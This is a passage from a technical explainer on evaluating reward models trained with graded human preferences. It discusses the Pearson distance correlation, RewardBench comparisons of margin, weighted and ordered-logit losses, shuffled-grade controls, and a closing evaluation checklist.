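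Even perfect predictions of grades would leave their meaning open. If raters grade confidence, a model can learn to predict confidence.

### The Pearson distance correlation

Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure that looks only at the size of gaps. Let $u$ be the true utility of an answer and $\hat u$ the reward model's estimate. For randomly drawn pairs of answers $X$ and $X'$, the Pearson distance correlation is

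$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}\big(|u(X)-u(X')|,\ |\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\big).$$

A value of 1 means the predicted sizes rise in a straight line with the true ones, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the value. The absolute value bars remove the sign, so the measure doesn't depend on which answer the model prefers.

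In the invented example below, a positive gap means that the model prefers the better answer.

| Error in the worse answer | True difference | Model 1's gap | Model 2's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Missing detail | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong fact | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Dangerous dose | 4 | 1 | −8 |

Model 1 ranks every pair correctly, but its correlation is −0.79 because its largest gap is for the typo and its smallest is for the dose. Model 2 has a correlation of 1 because each of its gaps is twice the true size, yet it strongly prefers the dangerous dose. Developers therefore also need to measure accuracy, and preferably the total value lost through wrong choices.

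In simulations with noisy choices and response times, the ordinary loss reached a correlation of 0.53, and ResponseRank, which also used the response times, reached 0.68. The ordinary loss also reached 0.53 when simulated raters never made mistakes, even though repeating a choice could not then have revealed the strength of the preference. This is probably because a neural network tends to give similar items similar utilities, so choices across many items still provide some information about differences in utility.

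Nobody knows the true utilities of real answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on a whole dataset and treating its rewards as the true utilities when testing models trained on subsets. This can show how efficiently a method recovers what the full-data model learned, but it cannot separate intensity from confidence. The full-data model would have a large reward gap for P and might have almost none for Q, so a model with the correct gaps would get a lower score.

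Better, though still imperfect, reference values could come from people who rate the answers separately, or from answers containing errors whose severity the developers know. If two independent groups' ratings of how much better one answer is than another correlate at 0.5, even a perfect model's scores would be expected to correlate at only about 0.71 with either group's ratings. Each pair should also contain answers to the same prompt, because comparisons within prompts do not establish whether a good poem should get a higher reward than a good tax answer.

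### Comparing losses on the same data

Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the HelpSteer2 preferences with three losses. They repeated the comparison with a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness scores. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. The overall score is the average of the four categories.

| Starting model | Loss | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
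|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Ordinary | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Llama | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Llama | Weighted | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness | Ordinary | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness | Weighted | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The weighted loss had the best overall score from both starting points. It was also the only one to improve on the helpfulness model, which scored 93.0. (Extrapolating the change in the network's parameters beyond the end of training raised the best score to 94.1.) But starting from Llama, the ordinary loss did best on reasoning and the margin loss did best on chat and safety, so the ranking depends partly on how much each category counts.

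The advantage nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues trained language models directly with the DPO versions of these losses. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the ordinary, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with intervals of about 3 points either way. These differences are too small to support much of a preference, although Wang and colleagues consider the weighted version the best.

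Afsharrad and colleagues compared six losses that use grades, with three smaller language models and two datasets. These are the losses' average RewardBench scores, as percentages. "Mirrored" describes the cutpoints.

| Dataset and model | Margin | Weighted | Soft label | Ordered logit, mirrored | Ordered logit, not mirrored | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
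| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 |

On RewardBench, the mirrored ordered logit came first in three of the six settings, the weighted loss in two and soft labels in one. The ordered logit also had the highest average over all six, 78.5 against 76.8 for the weighted loss, but with Zephyr on HelpSteer2 it tied for last. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, it came first in four settings, only two of which it had also won on RewardBench.

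Each score comes from a single training run, so chance may explain much of the ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues trained a similar-sized Llama model 30 times with the ordinary loss and found a standard deviation of 2.3 points on RewardBench. At that level of variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. The winners in the table led by 0.2 to 3.4 points. (Some of the variation came from using different training pairs in each run, so the true uncertainty here may be smaller.)

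The ordinary loss is also missing from the table, so the results help someone choose between ways of using grades, but not decide whether to use them at all.

### Smaller errors or smaller units?

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the mirrored ordered logit with the ordinary loss in one setting, Llama on HelpSteer2. They counted the RewardBench pairs that each model ranked wrongly and measured how much higher it scored the wrong answer. The model trained with the ordinary loss made 433 errors with an average gap of 3.827, while the one trained with the ordered logit made 282 with an average gap of 0.501. They conclude that the ordered logit's remaining errors are mostly low-confidence mistakes on ambiguous pairs.

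The smaller average could reflect smaller units. Dividing all of the ordinary model's rewards by 7.64 would reduce its average wrong gap to 0.501 without correcting any errors. Its largest wrong gaps would fall from about 20 to about 2.6. The ordered logit's largest wrong gaps were about 2.5, so both the average and the maximum shrank by about as much as a change of units would shrink them.

The ordered logit and the ordinary loss are likely to give rewards in different units, because the ordered logit's penalty on large cutpoints also keeps rewards small and the ordinary loss has no such penalty. In a similar model trained on HelpSteer3, validation rewards settled at about 0 to 2 for chosen answers and −1 to −2 for rejected ones.

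Dividing the average wrong gap by the typical gap on correctly ranked pairs would remove the effect of units. Afsharrad and colleagues don't report the typical correct gap for either model. If that gap were 2 for the ordered logit and 15.3 for the ordinary model, the ratio would be 0.25 for both. Such a difference in units would not affect reinforcement learning if developers scaled the penalty for moving away from the original model by the same factor.

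The units matter for anyone who reads the gaps as probabilities. A gap of 3.827 on a wrongly ranked pair means that the ordinary model assigned a probability of 98% to the wrong answer, while a gap of 0.501 means 62%. The smaller gap could reflect better calibration, but a model that never assigned a probability above 62% would also have small gaps on wrongly ranked pairs. Testing calibration on all pairs, including those ranked correctly, would settle the question.

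The number of errors does not depend on units, so its fall is better evidence for the ordered logit. However, 282 errors in 2,985 pairs imply an accuracy of 90.6%, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmark table. The table's model for this setting exceeded 90% only on chat, where it scored 94.1%, and it scored 72.8% on hard chat. The two results may come from different checkpoints.

### Shuffled grades and other controls

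Adding grades to a loss changes the information available to the model. A margin or ranking can also reduce overfitting, and a weight changes how much each pair affects training. A higher benchmark score could come from any of these effects.

The random-ranking control of Kaufmann and colleagues is an example. These are the scores behind it.

| Training signal | Held-out MultiPref pairs | RewardBench 2 |
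|---|---|---|
| Choices only, three passes over the data | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| Choices only, two passes | 74.2% | 51.1% |
| Random rankings | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| Rankings by response time | 72.4% | 47.2% |
| Rankings by stated grade | 73.9% | 53.2% |

Random rankings improved on the main choice-only model for MultiPref, but stopping that model one pass earlier helped more. Response times did about as well as random rankings on both tests, so they probably gave the model almost no information about preference strength.

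On RewardBench 2, training with stated grades barely beat training on choices alone, but it beat training with random rankings by 5.5 points. The larger difference suggests that the grades carried information, even if using them helped little in practice. The random version isn't an exact control, though, because it ranked comparisons in pairs, while a third of the comparisons in the stated-grade version had no partner with a different grade and kept the ordinary loss.

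The benefit also depends on the loss. Ranking pairs by rater agreement gave a 3.0-point gain, but using the same agreement scores as soft labels gave only 0.5, which could easily be chance. A small improvement therefore doesn't prove that a signal contains little information.

Shuffling the real grades gives a closer control. The developer keeps every choice but shuffles the grades between pairs, so the share of each grade stays the same. Shuffling only within each rater's work also preserves differences between lenient and strict raters, and shuffling within each topic preserves the tendency of, say, programming pairs to get stronger grades. If a reward model trained on the real grades does better than one trained on grades shuffled within both rater and topic, the real grades must contain information about individual pairs.

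When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced labels with random ones, they changed the preferred answer as well as the grade. It is therefore unsurprising that the RewardBench average fell from 84.3% to 53.2% when every label was random. Shifting every label by one grade hardly changed the average.

Another useful control for a margin or weighted loss is to give every pair the average margin or weight, which tests whether the loss helps without any information from grades. If run-to-run variation is 2.3 points, reliably detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 20 runs of each version, which may be practical only with small models.

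Developers can't tell from these controls whether useful grades measured intensity or confidence. To find out, they need test pairs where one is high and the other is low. The gaps below are invented, and each is divided by its model's median gap.

| Test pair | Shuffled grades | Real grades of intensity | Real grades of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious typo | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Obvious serious error | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
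| Serious error that is hard to check | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Compared with shuffled grades, intensity grades shrink the typo's gap and widen the gap for the serious error that is hard to check, while confidence grades do the opposite. The obvious serious error does little to distinguish the two kinds of grade because both widen its gap. The results may be less clear if the model can't recognise the hard error, so developers should include errors at several levels of difficulty.

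### A short checklist

1. Report accuracy at each grade alongside how often raters agree at that grade.
2. Test predicted probabilities on votes from individual raters who did not label the training data.
3. Measure how well the model predicts the size of grades on pairs it ranks correctly, and compare it with always guessing the most common grade.
4. Correlate the size of gaps with independent ratings or errors of known severity, and report the value lost through wrong choices.
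5. Divide gaps by each model's typical gap before comparing models trained with different losses.
6. Train controls with no grades, a constant grade and shuffled grades, and repeat each run.
7. Include obvious typos and serious errors that are hard to check in the test set.
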